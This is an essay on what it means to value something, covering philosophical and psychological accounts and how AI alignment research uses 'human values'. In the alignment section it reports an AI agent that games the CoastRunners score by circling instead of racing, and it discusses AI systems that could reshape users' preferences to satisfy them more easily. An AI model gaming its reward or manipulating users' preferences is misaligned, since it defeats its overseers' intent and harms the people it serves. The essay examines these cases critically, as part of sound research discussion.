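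One of Frankfurt's examples causes trouble for this definition. A physician who treats addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to want the drug. But he has no wish to take it, and may arrange things so that he can't, so he doesn't seem to value it. Lewis could reply that the physician wants the craving only as a means to understanding his patients, so this second-order desire doesn't count. That is reasonable, but it makes the definition depend on why someone wants to want a thing. The obvious good reason is that she thinks the thing is worth wanting, which brings back the sort of judgement Lewis was trying to do without.

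Gary Watson (1975) raises a more basic objection in *Free Agency*. He points out that second-order desires are only desires, so adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. The unwilling addict has one desire for the drug, one against it, and a third about which should win. It isn't clear why the third should represent his own view, since he might care as little about his second-order desires as the wanton cares about his cravings. Adding a fourth desire, about the third, would raise the same question.

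Frankfurt had anticipated this. He wrote that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he can refuse to consider whether he wants to want that. Watson answers that stopping there is arbitrary unless the commitment has some authority. If it does, the levels are unnecessary, because people can commit directly to a course of action. On Friday, Ana usually asks what to do on Saturday, and seldom which desire she wants to be moved by.

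Michael Bratman replaced the higher-order desire with a policy. Ana might have a policy of taking her desire for company into account when she plans a weekend, and of ignoring her desire for cigarettes. Unlike a passing desire about a desire, a policy organises her conduct over months. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, consider this the most plausible account of its kind, but they ask whether Ana could have the policy while believing that her desire for company gave her no reason to act. If she could, the policy would hardly make the desire more her own. If she couldn't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to judging that the desire gives her a reason.

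### Thinking something worthwhile

Watson's own account begins with that judgement. His best-known example is a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. When she judges what to do, she gives drowning the child no positive value, so there is nothing for other considerations to outweigh.

Her desire therefore differs from one that is merely outweighed. Watson compares two men who both abstain from sex, so a record of their choices would look the same. One thinks that sex has some value but that he will have a more fulfilling life without it, so he gives something up. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and believes he loses nothing by abstaining.

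Watson explains the difference using two systems. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a good deal, because valuing something partly consists in wanting it in the right circumstances. If Ana claimed to value charity but never felt any inclination to give, that would be evidence against her claim. When the two systems diverge, a person may do what she doesn't value, and Watson thinks this explains why some intentional actions are unfree.

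Gary Watson identifies a person's values with the aims and principles that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. Appetite can contribute to these values. People value dinner partly because they get hungry, and most would think they had lost something if a capsule fed them and took away their hunger. Some motives that sound moral don't reflect a person's values in this sense. A man brought up to believe that divorce is always wicked may feel guilty about leaving his wife long after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay. His guilt comes from his upbringing, even though he no longer values staying married.

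*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson gives no test for whether these judgements deserve to overrule desires, and so only moves the regress from desires to values. Watson does explain why a person's values represent her. A person can reject any one of her values, but only from the standpoint of her other values, and if she rejected them all she would have no point of view left. This doesn't show that her values are good, but a definition of valuing shouldn't have to, because people can value worthless things.

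The philosopher Charles Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, distinguishes "simple weighing" from what he considers a deeper kind of judgement, "strong evaluation". Someone deciding whether to eat now or swim first is weighing two attractive options, and she can have both by eating later. A soldier who is tempted to run away but thinks it would be cowardly is making a strong evaluation, because he judges the desire itself to be unworthy. No change of timing would let him both run away and be brave, since being brave partly consists in resisting that temptation.

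People can disagree about which kind of conflict they face. In Taylor's example, a man who eats too much may see his problem as a matter of dignity and degradation, or as a matter of his cholesterol and how easily he can climb stairs. Taylor argues that the description he chooses partly shapes what his eating means to him, but that the description can still be wrong. Ana's conflict involves strong evaluation if she thinks it would be shabby to break a promise just to enjoy good weather. But valuing something can't always require strong evaluation, because Ana may value her vegetable patch for years without thinking that gardeners are nobler than other people.

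### Putting the parts together

Watson later withdrew part of his account, writing in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987) that he had confused valuing something with judging it good. People judge many things good that they don't personally value. For example, someone may agree that birdwatching is a good way to spend one's life but not care when the local marsh is drained.

Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing", from his collection *Equality and Tradition* (2010), gives an account that explains what this man lacks. On Scheffler's view, valuing something normally involves four things:

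1. believing that it is good or worthwhile;
2. being susceptible to various emotions about it, depending on how things go;
3. regarding those emotions as appropriate;
4. being disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

If Ana values her friendship with her colleague, she thinks it is worth having, and she would be hurt if he stopped speaking to her. She would think the hurt justified, unlike her irritation when he beats her at cards. When he needs to move a wardrobe, she sees that as a reason to help. The man who approves of birdwatching believes it is worthwhile, but he has no such feelings about it and doesn't see it as giving him reasons to act.

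Valerie Tiberius, in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), gives desire a more explicit place. On her account, a person who values something in the fullest sense has a relatively stable pattern of desires, emotions and judgements about it that support one another. The judgements concern what matters in planning one's life and assessing how it is going. Tiberius uses this account in a theory of welfare. The account also allows for degrees of valuing, since a pattern can be more or less stable and complete.

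Stability is different from strength. Sayre-McCord and Smith illustrate this with a mother who is equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. A few results could change her mind about the Swans, but nothing would change her mind about her son. Desires also vary in both strength and stability, and the urge in Watson's example is strong but very short-lived. But stability isn't enough for valuing. Sayre-McCord and Smith note that an alcoholic's desire to drink can be a central part of who she is, even when she sincerely wishes it didn't move her. Scanlon similarly observes that a desire may belong to someone because of its role in her life, whether or not she freely adopted it.

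The table applies the accounts to the mother in Watson's example and to a case on which they disagree. Suppose that Ana thinks opera is among the finest things people have made. She wishes she loved it, and for its own sake rather than to impress anyone. But every opera she has seen has bored her, and she never feels inclined to see another.

| Account | What it looks for | Does the mother value harming her child? | Does Ana value opera? |
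|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A desire to desire it | No, she wishes she didn't have the urge | Yes |
| Watson in 1975 | A judgement that it is worthwhile, with some grip on motivation | No, she sees nothing good in it | Doubtful, since she is never inclined to go |
| Taylor | A judgement that the desire for it is higher or worthier | No, she finds the urge vile | Yes, if she thinks that loving opera is a better way to live |
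| Scheffler | Belief, emotions that seem appropriate, and seeing reasons | No, she has no such belief and sees no such reason | No, it leaves her cold |
| Tiberius | A stable pattern of desire, emotion and judgement | No, the urge passes and her other attitudes oppose it | At most partly |

The accounts all give the right answer about the mother. Scheffler and Tiberius can also easily explain why she still values her child while she has the urge. She remains disposed to love him, to be horrified if he slips under the water, and to treat his safety as a reason to act. If the urge came back every evening for a month, it would become fairly stable, but it would still conflict with her other attitudes.

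Scheffler's account seems closest to the truth about opera. Ana could naturally say that she recognises opera's value but has never managed to value it herself, which Lewis's definition rules out. But requiring emotion can seem harsh. A severely depressed father may feel nothing for his children for weeks, and few people would conclude that he has stopped valuing them. Scheffler can answer that the father is still susceptible to the feelings but his illness is suppressing them. That answer is harder to defend if the numbness lasts for years.

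### What psychologists measure

Psychologists have studied values mostly by asking people about them. Their most widely used theory comes from Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 defined values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He later added that values are beliefs linked to feeling, that people use them as standards for judging actions and events, and that each person ranks them by importance. His definition therefore combines goals, affect, judgement and preference, much as the philosophers' composite accounts do.

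This separates values from several related notions. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something in particular, such as a politician or a holiday. A norm tells the members of a group how to behave, whether or not they care about it. A trait describes what someone tends to be like. A quick-tempered man may dislike his temper, and need not regard it as a guiding principle. Some traits are still related to values. When Laura Parks-Leduc, Gilad Feldman and Anat Bardi pooled 60 studies in 2015, they found a correlation of about 0.6 between agreeableness and valuing benevolence, but hardly any relation between neuroticism and any value.

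Schwartz's original theory has ten values, which he later divided more finely into nineteen. He arranged them in a circle by how easily people can pursue them together. The table follows the order of the circle, so its last value is next to its first on the circle.

| Value | What the person aims at |
|---|---|
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to her |
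| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social expectations |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of her culture or religion |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of her society |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for herself |

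Conformity and tradition share one slice of the circle, with tradition further from the centre. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and to rate the values on the opposite side low. For example, someone who gives great weight to power usually gives less to universalism. Researchers have found roughly this arrangement in dozens of countries.

In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate items such as "an exciting life" as guiding principles, from −1 for something opposed to their values to 7 for something of supreme importance. In the less abstract Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people with various aims and rate how much each person resembles them.

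Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose Ana rates benevolence 5 and averages 5 overall, while her colleague rates it 4 and averages 3. Her rating is higher, but her adjusted score is 0 and his is 1, because only he rates benevolence above his own average. Schwartz is interested in how important each value is to a person relative to the others, since most people approve of all ten to some extent and have to choose between them.

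### How well measured values predict behaviour

In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Schwartz asked people how often they did things that express each value, such as observing traditional customs on holidays. The correlations between each value and its own behaviours ranged from roughly 0.3 to nearly 0.7. They were highest for stimulation and tradition, and low for benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. The correlations were generally weaker when partners or peers reported the behaviour, so some of the agreement in the self-reports probably came from people describing themselves consistently.

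A correlation of 0.3 is modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average on the value will also be above average on the behaviour about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With a correlation of 0.7, the figure is about 75 per cent. Studies of particular subjects often find still weaker links. In 2013 Megan Hurst, Helga Dittmar and colleagues combined several studies and found a correlation of only about −0.2 between placing a high value on money and possessions and behaving in environmentally friendly ways.

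The gap exists partly because values are general and acts are specific. The same problem affects attitudes. In 1979 Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard reported a study of married women's use of contraceptive pills over two years. The women's attitude to birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill, while their attitude to using the pill during those two years correlated at 0.57. How much Ana values benevolence may likewise be a poor predictor of what she does on one Saturday, when the weather, the stairs and her other values also matter. It should be a better predictor of how often she helps people over a year.

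Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social pressure also weakens the link between values and behaviour. Nearly everyone is expected to help colleagues and be polite, so people who care little about benevolence do these things too. Few people face similar pressure to go skydiving, and those who go mostly want the excitement.

To act on a value, people also have to think of it when it is relevant. In experiments by Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland in 2002, drawing people's attention to environmental values led them to choose greener products, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. People also don't always do what they have decided to do. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

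So a weak correlation needn't mean that people are wrong about their values. Watson would expect some gap, because a person's motivational system contains much that she doesn't value. But the questionnaires measure only part of what Scheffler and Tiberius mean by valuing. A respondent reports what she regards as important, or whom she thinks she resembles, and she can do this without revealing whether she would be upset to lose the things she rates highly. Ana could give music a high rating even if it bores her.

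### Values in how people divide up their options

Some values may be hard to report because they affect which options a person considers. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now a convinced atheist. Her conscious thoughts, feelings and choices are secular, but when she plans lunch she asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still separates Shabbat from the rest of the week. Someone who asked instead whether to have something spicy might choose a different lunch.

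Aronowitz argues that Masha has two sets of values. Masha uses her explicit values to assign worth to outcomes when she decides. Her latent values persist in how she divides up the possibilities. Aronowitz takes this framework from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state. Before the agent can learn, something has to determine what counts as a state and what counts as an action.

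A machine's designer can choose these divisions to suit the rewards. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a hedge maze. For any way of representing the maze,

worth of a representation = expected payoff of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

A floor plan might allow a payoff of 9 at a cost of 1, and a full three-dimensional model a payoff of 10 at a cost of 6. The floor plan is therefore worth 8 and the model 4, so the robot should use the floor plan. A robot that trims the hedges would also need their heights. An observer who saw only the two robots' representations could probably guess which robot had which job. But the designer derived the representations from the rewards, so they reflect what the robots value and add nothing to it.

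According to Aronowitz, people are different because they don't rebuild their divisions whenever their values change. Rebuilding them would take a lot of work, which would be wasted if they changed their minds again. The way Masha divides up her meals therefore contains information about her values that nobody could derive from her current explicit values, and it has an intelligible history. Aronowitz concludes that this way of dividing meals is part of her valuing rather than a trace of it.

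The first half of this is plausible, though Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested whether old values survive in this way. The conclusion is more doubtful, because people's divisions also come from sources that have little to do with value. In one experiment she cites, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when a moving person changed direction, and German speakers didn't, apparently because French uses a new verb at that point. This doesn't show that French speakers value changes of direction. If Masha is amused to notice her question about meat and dairy, and would happily drop it, the question looks more like a habit of this kind than a sign of what she values. Unease about dropping it would be better evidence that she still values something in her former life, but that evidence would include a feeling.

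### When desire, feeling and judgement conflict

Masha also illustrates the main objection to composite accounts, which is that they may leave unclear what a person values when her desires, feelings and judgements conflict. Huckleberry Finn wants to protect Jim and feels for him, but judges that he ought to report him. If any two of desire, feeling and judgement are enough for valuing, Huck values Jim's freedom. He doesn't value it if all three are required, or if a contrary judgement is enough to rule out valuing, as in Watson's early account.

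Specifying what Huck is supposed to value removes some of the difficulty. People can value persons and things as well as acts and outcomes. Huck plainly values Jim, since he enjoys his company, worries about him and treats Jim's troubles as reasons to act. It remains unclear whether he values helping a slave to escape, which he thinks is wrong.

Tiberius can say that Huck values this partly, and that he would value it more fully if his attitudes supported one another. But he could bring them into harmony either by giving up his judgement or by suppressing his sympathy, and the demand for harmony doesn't favour either. It helps to ask which attitudes would survive more experience and reflection. Getting to know Jim better would probably strengthen Huck's sympathy and weaken what he was taught about slavery. That gives him a reason to trust his sympathy, but this prediction is about what he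 would come to value, not what he values now.

Some conflicts would survive any amount of reflection. Watson accepts that a person's standpoint may not be fully determinate, and suspects that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint. Frankfurt likewise thought that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires could leave a person unable to act, or make him a bystander to his own actions. This may be true of extreme cases, but most people have some divided attitudes and still function.

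The objection would be serious if every question about what someone values had to have an answer. Questions about preferences don't always have answers either. People often have no ranking of two options until they have to choose, and nobody concludes that they have no preferences. Huck wants to help Jim, feels for him and disapproves of helping him. A verdict about Huck's "real" values would add nothing to that description. Someone who told him that he really valued Jim's freedom would partly be advising him which side to take.

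## Which of these a theory of human values should target

Nobody has to decide what Huckleberry Finn really valued. But an economist who wants to know whether a policy makes people better off, or an engineer who wants an AI system to serve them, has to go by some of their attitudes and ignore others. The attitudes they go by are their target. They might want it to meet any of these requirements:

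1. It predicts what the person will do.
2. It tracks her good, so that she is better off when others act on it.
3. It leaves out compulsions, and desires that other people gave her by manipulation.
4. It extends to situations she has never faced.
5. Researchers can measure it at a reasonable cost.

These requirements conflict. Suppose Ana opens a video app at eleven most nights and scrolls until one, although she enjoys only the first twenty minutes and wishes she would read instead. She will probably do it again tonight, and a theory whose target leaves out her compulsion will fail to predict that. The app's owner can easily log every minute she watches, but finding out whether she thinks her evenings are well spent means asking her, and her answer may depend on how the question is worded. The log would also be little help in predicting what she would do if the app closed down. Knowing that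 she opens it when she is lonely would help more, because it suggests she might ring a friend instead.

The table gives a rough assessment of six possible targets.

| Target | Predicts behaviour | Tracks her good | Leaves out compulsion | Extends to new situations | Easy to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her record of choices | Well, if little changes | Only if she chooses well | No | Poorly | Yes |
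| Her total preferences | Well | Partly, since they also reflect her promises | Not if they determine her choices | Yes | No |
| Her current goals | Until she reaches them | Only if they are good for her | Mostly | Poorly | Fairly |
| Her moral commitments | Sometimes | No, they concern what she owes | Mostly | Yes | Fairly, by asking |
| What she enjoys | Partly | Partly | Yes, if she craves it without liking it | Only if she can foresee her feelings | Fairly |
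| What she values, in Scheffler's or Tiberius's sense | Modestly | Largely, on some theories | Yes | Yes | No, it takes long interviews |

Manipulation isn't in the table because a skilled manipulator could change any of the six. Ruling out manipulation would require knowing how Ana came to have an attitude as well as what the attitude is.

### What makes Ana better off

Economists commonly measure welfare by preference satisfaction. On this theory, Ana is better off the more closely the world matches her preferences. The theory explains why a day at the lake can be good for her and dull for her colleague, and it doesn't require anyone else to decide what a good life is. But it can't use total preferences, since Ana may rank helping first because of her promise and still have a worse day.

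Some preferences also have nothing to do with the life of the person who holds them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who meets a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and wants him to recover. Years later he does, but she never hears of it. Her preference is satisfied, but it is hard to see how her life has gone any better.

Defenders therefore count only preferences about a person's own life, and only those she would have if she were well informed. It isn't clear which of Ana's preferences are about her own life, since the move is her colleague's business but takes up her Saturday. The information requirement causes trouble too, because if Ana knew as much about wine as a professional taster, she might want a bottle that would be wasted on her as she is. The American philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed Ana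 would want the actual Ana to want. This solves the wine problem, but nobody can observe the fully informed Ana, so the theory loses much of the measurability that attracted economists to it.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman argued that satisfying a preference doesn't in itself make anyone better off. He still considers preferences good evidence of what benefits people, provided that they are choosing for their own benefit, know enough about the options and judge them competently. Ana probably meets these conditions when she buys running shoes. She doesn't when she keeps a promise, because she isn't choosing for her own benefit, or when she picks a pension she doesn't understand.

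An economist can use this approach without a theory of welfare, much as a patient can trust a doctor without a theory of health. But checking whether Ana judges her welfare competently requires some idea of what welfare is. Common sense is enough when she chooses shoes, though when she chooses between a satisfying career and a lucrative one, people who disagree about welfare will also disagree about whether she has chosen well.

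Hedonists define Ana's welfare as the balance of pleasure over displeasure in her life. This handles craving well, because getting something she wants but doesn't like adds nothing to her welfare. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which describes a machine that could give someone any experiences she wanted while she floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, apparently because they want to actually have friends and write novels, not just feel as if they do.

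Their answers may partly reflect a reluctance to change. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their lives outside it, nearly half wanted to stay. This weakens the argument from people's reactions, but it doesn't support hedonism much, because a hedonist should expect nearly everyone with a pleasant simulated life to stay.

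Tiberius holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her and that she can pursue together over time. Tiberius's composite account of valuing excludes Ana's urge to smoke. It can also explain why some of the students who chose a career over their interests, though they expected to be less happy, may not have been mistaken.

The theory has more difficulty with people who have learned to value too little. A woman who grew up believing that her education didn't matter may want to serve her brothers, feel proud when she does, and judge that this is her proper place. Her desires, feelings and judgements support one another. Tiberius can reply that such a woman nearly always has other values, such as her health or her daughters' safety, which the arrangement frustrates. That is probably true of most real cases. But if this woman had no such values, the theory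 would have to either accept that she was living well or criticise her values by a standard she doesn't share.

### "Human values" in alignment research

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually train them partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

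Researchers often describe a machine aligned with people's choices as aligned with human values, but those choices are preferences. According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), such strategies tend to assume that preferences are concrete expressions of values, and therefore that aligning a machine with one aligns it with the other.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how 94 frequently cited papers treat values. Of these papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, yet 90 per cent treated them as measurable. While 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, only 9 per cent based values on principles. In addition, 91 per cent didn't specify which group's values were at issue.

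These figures describe one part of the field. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, most of them about training on human feedback, and collected later papers that cited them, so preferences were likely to dominate. It was also hard to tell whether a paper defined values. Pairs of annotators agreed about 75 per cent of the time, but their kappa, a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.22. Kappa tends to be low when most items get the same answer, so the 79 per cent figure still has some value, but it is approximate.

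McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, using a different collection of 172 articles published up to November 2023. They found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI system should be aligned with. They suggest that values are the most general of the three, that goals are what people form when they apply their values to a situation, and that preferences are priorities among options, based on values and goals. These definitions would make the literature more consistent, but they don't cover a preference that comes from a craving, or the goal of a volunteer who reads out words only because a psychologist asked him to.

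Some researchers prefer to keep the word "values" vague. In one online exchange, a defender of this choice explained that newcomers to alignment immediately start arguing over which principles an AI system should follow. The defender thought it was harder to make a system reliably aim at anything, and that a noncommittal word keeps attention on that problem. "Values" can also stand in for something in human psychology that nobody yet understands, and that "preferences", with its fixed mathematical meaning, would misdescribe.

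Critics in the same exchange replied that readers can't tell the vagueness is deliberate, and that "alignment target" or "the developer's goal" would be just as noncommittal and much clearer. One also objected to using "human values" for whatever a human-like mind could want. A system might know that people can want chocolate cake and can want to avoid disease, but to optimise for both it would also have to know how much of one they would give up for the other.

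A placeholder seems harmless in research on whether a system can follow any target at all, but it causes problems when someone has to write instructions for the people who compare answers. These people could choose the answer they like better, the one that would do the user more good, or the one they think is right, and these may be different answers.

### Six things an assistant could follow

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six possible targets, which the table adapts to a small case. On Thursday evening Ana tells an AI assistant, "Clear my Saturday." She is thinking of a haircut and an exercise class, and has forgotten about the move.

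| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she says | Cancel everything, including the move |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | Cancel the haircut and the class, with no guidance about the move |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows | Keep the move, because she has always turned up before |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Keep the move, if remembering the promise would change her mind |
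| Interests | What is best for her | Cancel the move to spare her back |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Keep the move, because she promised |

Following instructions literally can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In a real example Gabriel gives, programmers trained an AI system to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

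Following intentions avoids such mistakes, but a person may intend something foolish or cruel, or may have no intention about the matter at hand. An observer who relies on behaviour doesn't need to ask about intentions, and can learn how people react to one another. But behaviour provides little information about emergencies, which are rare, and many different preferences could explain the same behaviour. It also reflects addiction, and the wish that other people should suffer or stop doing harmless things. Gabriel adds Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may come to accept deprivation. A system that gave such people what they seemed to want would help keep them deprived.

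Information and clear thinking would correct some of these preferences but not malicious ones, because a well-informed person can reason efficiently about how to hurt someone. Some philosophers therefore hold that rationality also requires worthwhile aims, so it would be irrational to give up one's friends and health to count blades of grass. Gabriel thinks it unwise to build AI systems on this idea, because philosophers disagree about whether aims can be rational or irrational at all, and those who believe they can be also disagree about which ones are rational.

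People agree rather more about interests. Most accept that health, security, education and friendship are good for a person, and a system that protected these would be less likely to help people harm themselves. But it may be in someone's interest to steal, and a list of interests doesn't settle whose interests should come first when they conflict.

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles, partly because a principle can combine the other targets. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, the assistant would roughly do what Ana wants unless it would harm someone else. In practice the assistant would follow people's beliefs about value, and because these differ, Gabriel argues that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral views could accept. This is a sensible answer to the political question, but it moves somewhat away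 from Ana's own values, since a fair procedure may produce principles she rejects.

### The case for preferences

Preferences are popular with engineers for good reasons. The first is that a few assumptions allow them to turn choices into numbers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, who are critics of the approach, set out the usual formula, called Boltzmann rationality. For two options A and B, with utilities U(A) and U(B), it is

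probability of choosing A = e^(β·U(A)) / (e^(β·U(A)) + e^(β·U(B)))

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose U(A) is 2 and U(B) is 1. If β is 0, she chooses at random and takes A 50 per cent of the time. If β is 1, she takes A 73 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, 95 per cent. An engineer who fixes β at 1 and observes that people choose A 73 per cent of the time can infer a difference of about 1 in utility. The model allows for mistakes, and thousands of quick comparisons are enough to train it.

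Preferences also offer some neutrality between people. A designer who goes by them doesn't have to decide whether opera is better than swimming, or whether Ana's way of life is better than her colleague's. This matters more when a few companies make systems that millions of people use, since any view of the good life built into those systems would affect all of them. The neutrality is incomplete because someone has to decide whose preferences to collect and how to weigh them. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of the 94 papers they examined reported how many people had done the rating.

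A ranking also helps an assistant decide which of two things to do first when it can't do both at once. Total preferences can provide this ranking whatever kinds of motive are involved, so in principle an assistant that knew Ana's total preferences would need nothing else to choose as she would.

The most careful defence of targeting preferences is in *Human Compatible* (2019), where the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which are uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. If a user reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that she wouldn't like what the machine is about to do, so it has a reason to let her switch it off. A machine that was certain of its target would have no such reason. Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about in how the future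 might go, so the objection that people care about more than what they buy doesn't refute his proposal.

### What comparisons leave out

In that broad sense, preferences are much harder to observe than choices between two answers, partly because the formula can give the same result for very different preferences. If 100 people each compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A, the reward model rates A as somewhat better. That would be right if everyone slightly preferred A and sometimes chose B by mistake. But the rating would be the same if 73 people firmly preferred A and 27 found it offensive.

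People seem to want different things from AI systems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short answers in which people from 75 countries described, in their own words, how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and fewer than a quarter of respondents mentioned any other single value. But some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to express unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human a model should seem, and many distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do if asked.

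All the respondents were English-speaking online workers, and their answers averaged 40 words, so these were first thoughts. Two people independently coded a sample of the answers and agreed only moderately. Still, the open question recorded differences that a choice between two answers would have hidden. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also note that training on human feedback treats every choice alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a liking for short paragraphs.

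A person's own choices can hide just as much. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Economists have tried to correct the data by leaving out choices that people made while addicted or misinformed. But they need a standard for which choices to leave out, and the preference ranking doesn't contain one.

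Preferences also change, and AI systems can change them. Suppose Ana rates an evening of reading 8 and an evening of videos 5, and an app can offer only videos. After a month of cleverly chosen clips, she rates reading 4 and videos 9. An evening on the app is 3 points worse than reading by her old ratings and 5 points better by her new ones. An app designed to satisfy the preferences she will have next month can do better by changing them, and her preferences don't determine which set of ratings should count.

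*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should try to govern that influence. The paper's goal is for people's preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to those people on reflection. This makes the problem clearer than treating preferences as fixed does. But a system that can change what Ana wants may also be able to change what she accepts on reflection, so her approval afterwards is weak evidence that the influence was legitimate. Her approval beforehand would be better evidence, though people can't always know in advance what they will be glad to have learned.

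### Values as concepts that carry feeling

One alternative is to look for values in people's feelings. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) discusses hypothetical AI systems that would learn what people value and then act on it. Sotala objected that standard preference models describe only which choices a person makes in which situations, not her reasons for making them.

His example of why this matters comes from American property law. By tradition, a landowner also owned the air above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. To work out what to do about aeroplanes, someone would have needed to know why landowners preferred unlimited ownership, not only that they did. Their reasons could have shown that flights high overhead would do them little harm.

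Sotala's own account uses reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which an agent receives now, and value, which is the reward it can expect to reach from its present situation. The account has roughly four steps.

1. People find some experiences rewarding, such as food, company or relief from pain.
2. They learn which situations tend to lead to these rewards, and group similar situations under a concept, such as "home".
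3. The concept takes on a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which can change with circumstances.
4. Some concepts keep this feeling even when they no longer lead to the original reward. People then value them for their own sake.

An AI system could try to map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, then use the map to rank possible outcomes. It could estimate how rewarding she would find living in a new situation. To avoid manipulating her, it would also judge its own actions by her existing values. If she would be appalled at the idea of a machine rewriting her mind to make her easier to please, the system shouldn't do it.

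Sotala knew that people can want things without liking them, and he focused on liking. His intuition was that the values that truly matter to people involve liking, whereas wanting without liking is closer to an undesired compulsion. He called this a preliminary conjecture. He also listed eight criteria for a definition of values, including psychological realism and the ability to represent inner conflict, and admitted that his account didn't fully meet them. It wasn't specific enough to yield new predictions, and it couldn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

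Targeting liking gives the right answer about Ana and the cigarette. But unpleasant feelings can mislead a value learner as badly as cravings can, as one of Sotala's own examples shows. A man who is afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any situation where someone might invite him to one. A system that inferred his values from his feelings would record that he disvalues invitations. He would probably say that he values his friends and wishes he weren't so frightened. The man who feels guilty about divorce, but no longer sees anything wrong with it, poses the same problem. In both cases the feeling is real, and the system needs to learn whether the person considers it appropriate.

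### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether an AI system needs to follow anyone's whole set of values. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change, conflict from one setting to another, and may involve things people can't or won't measure on one scale. If Ana wants one thing on Thursday and another on Saturday, "act on Ana's preferences" has no clear meaning. Learning a reward function may still work for a narrow task where people are content to trade one thing against another, such as choosing between a quick route and a scenic one.

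For broader systems, they propose norms suited to the system's social role. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, and other systems should follow the standards for their own jobs. Everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its norms. The result would be many systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system that tried to satisfy humanity's combined preferences.

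Human professions already work somewhat like this. Ana's accountant doesn't need to know whether she values friendship above achievement. He has to keep accurate books, keep her affairs confidential and refuse to help her cheat. If Ana would prefer a false tax return, he shouldn't prepare one, and nobody has to decide whether that preference reflects her true values.

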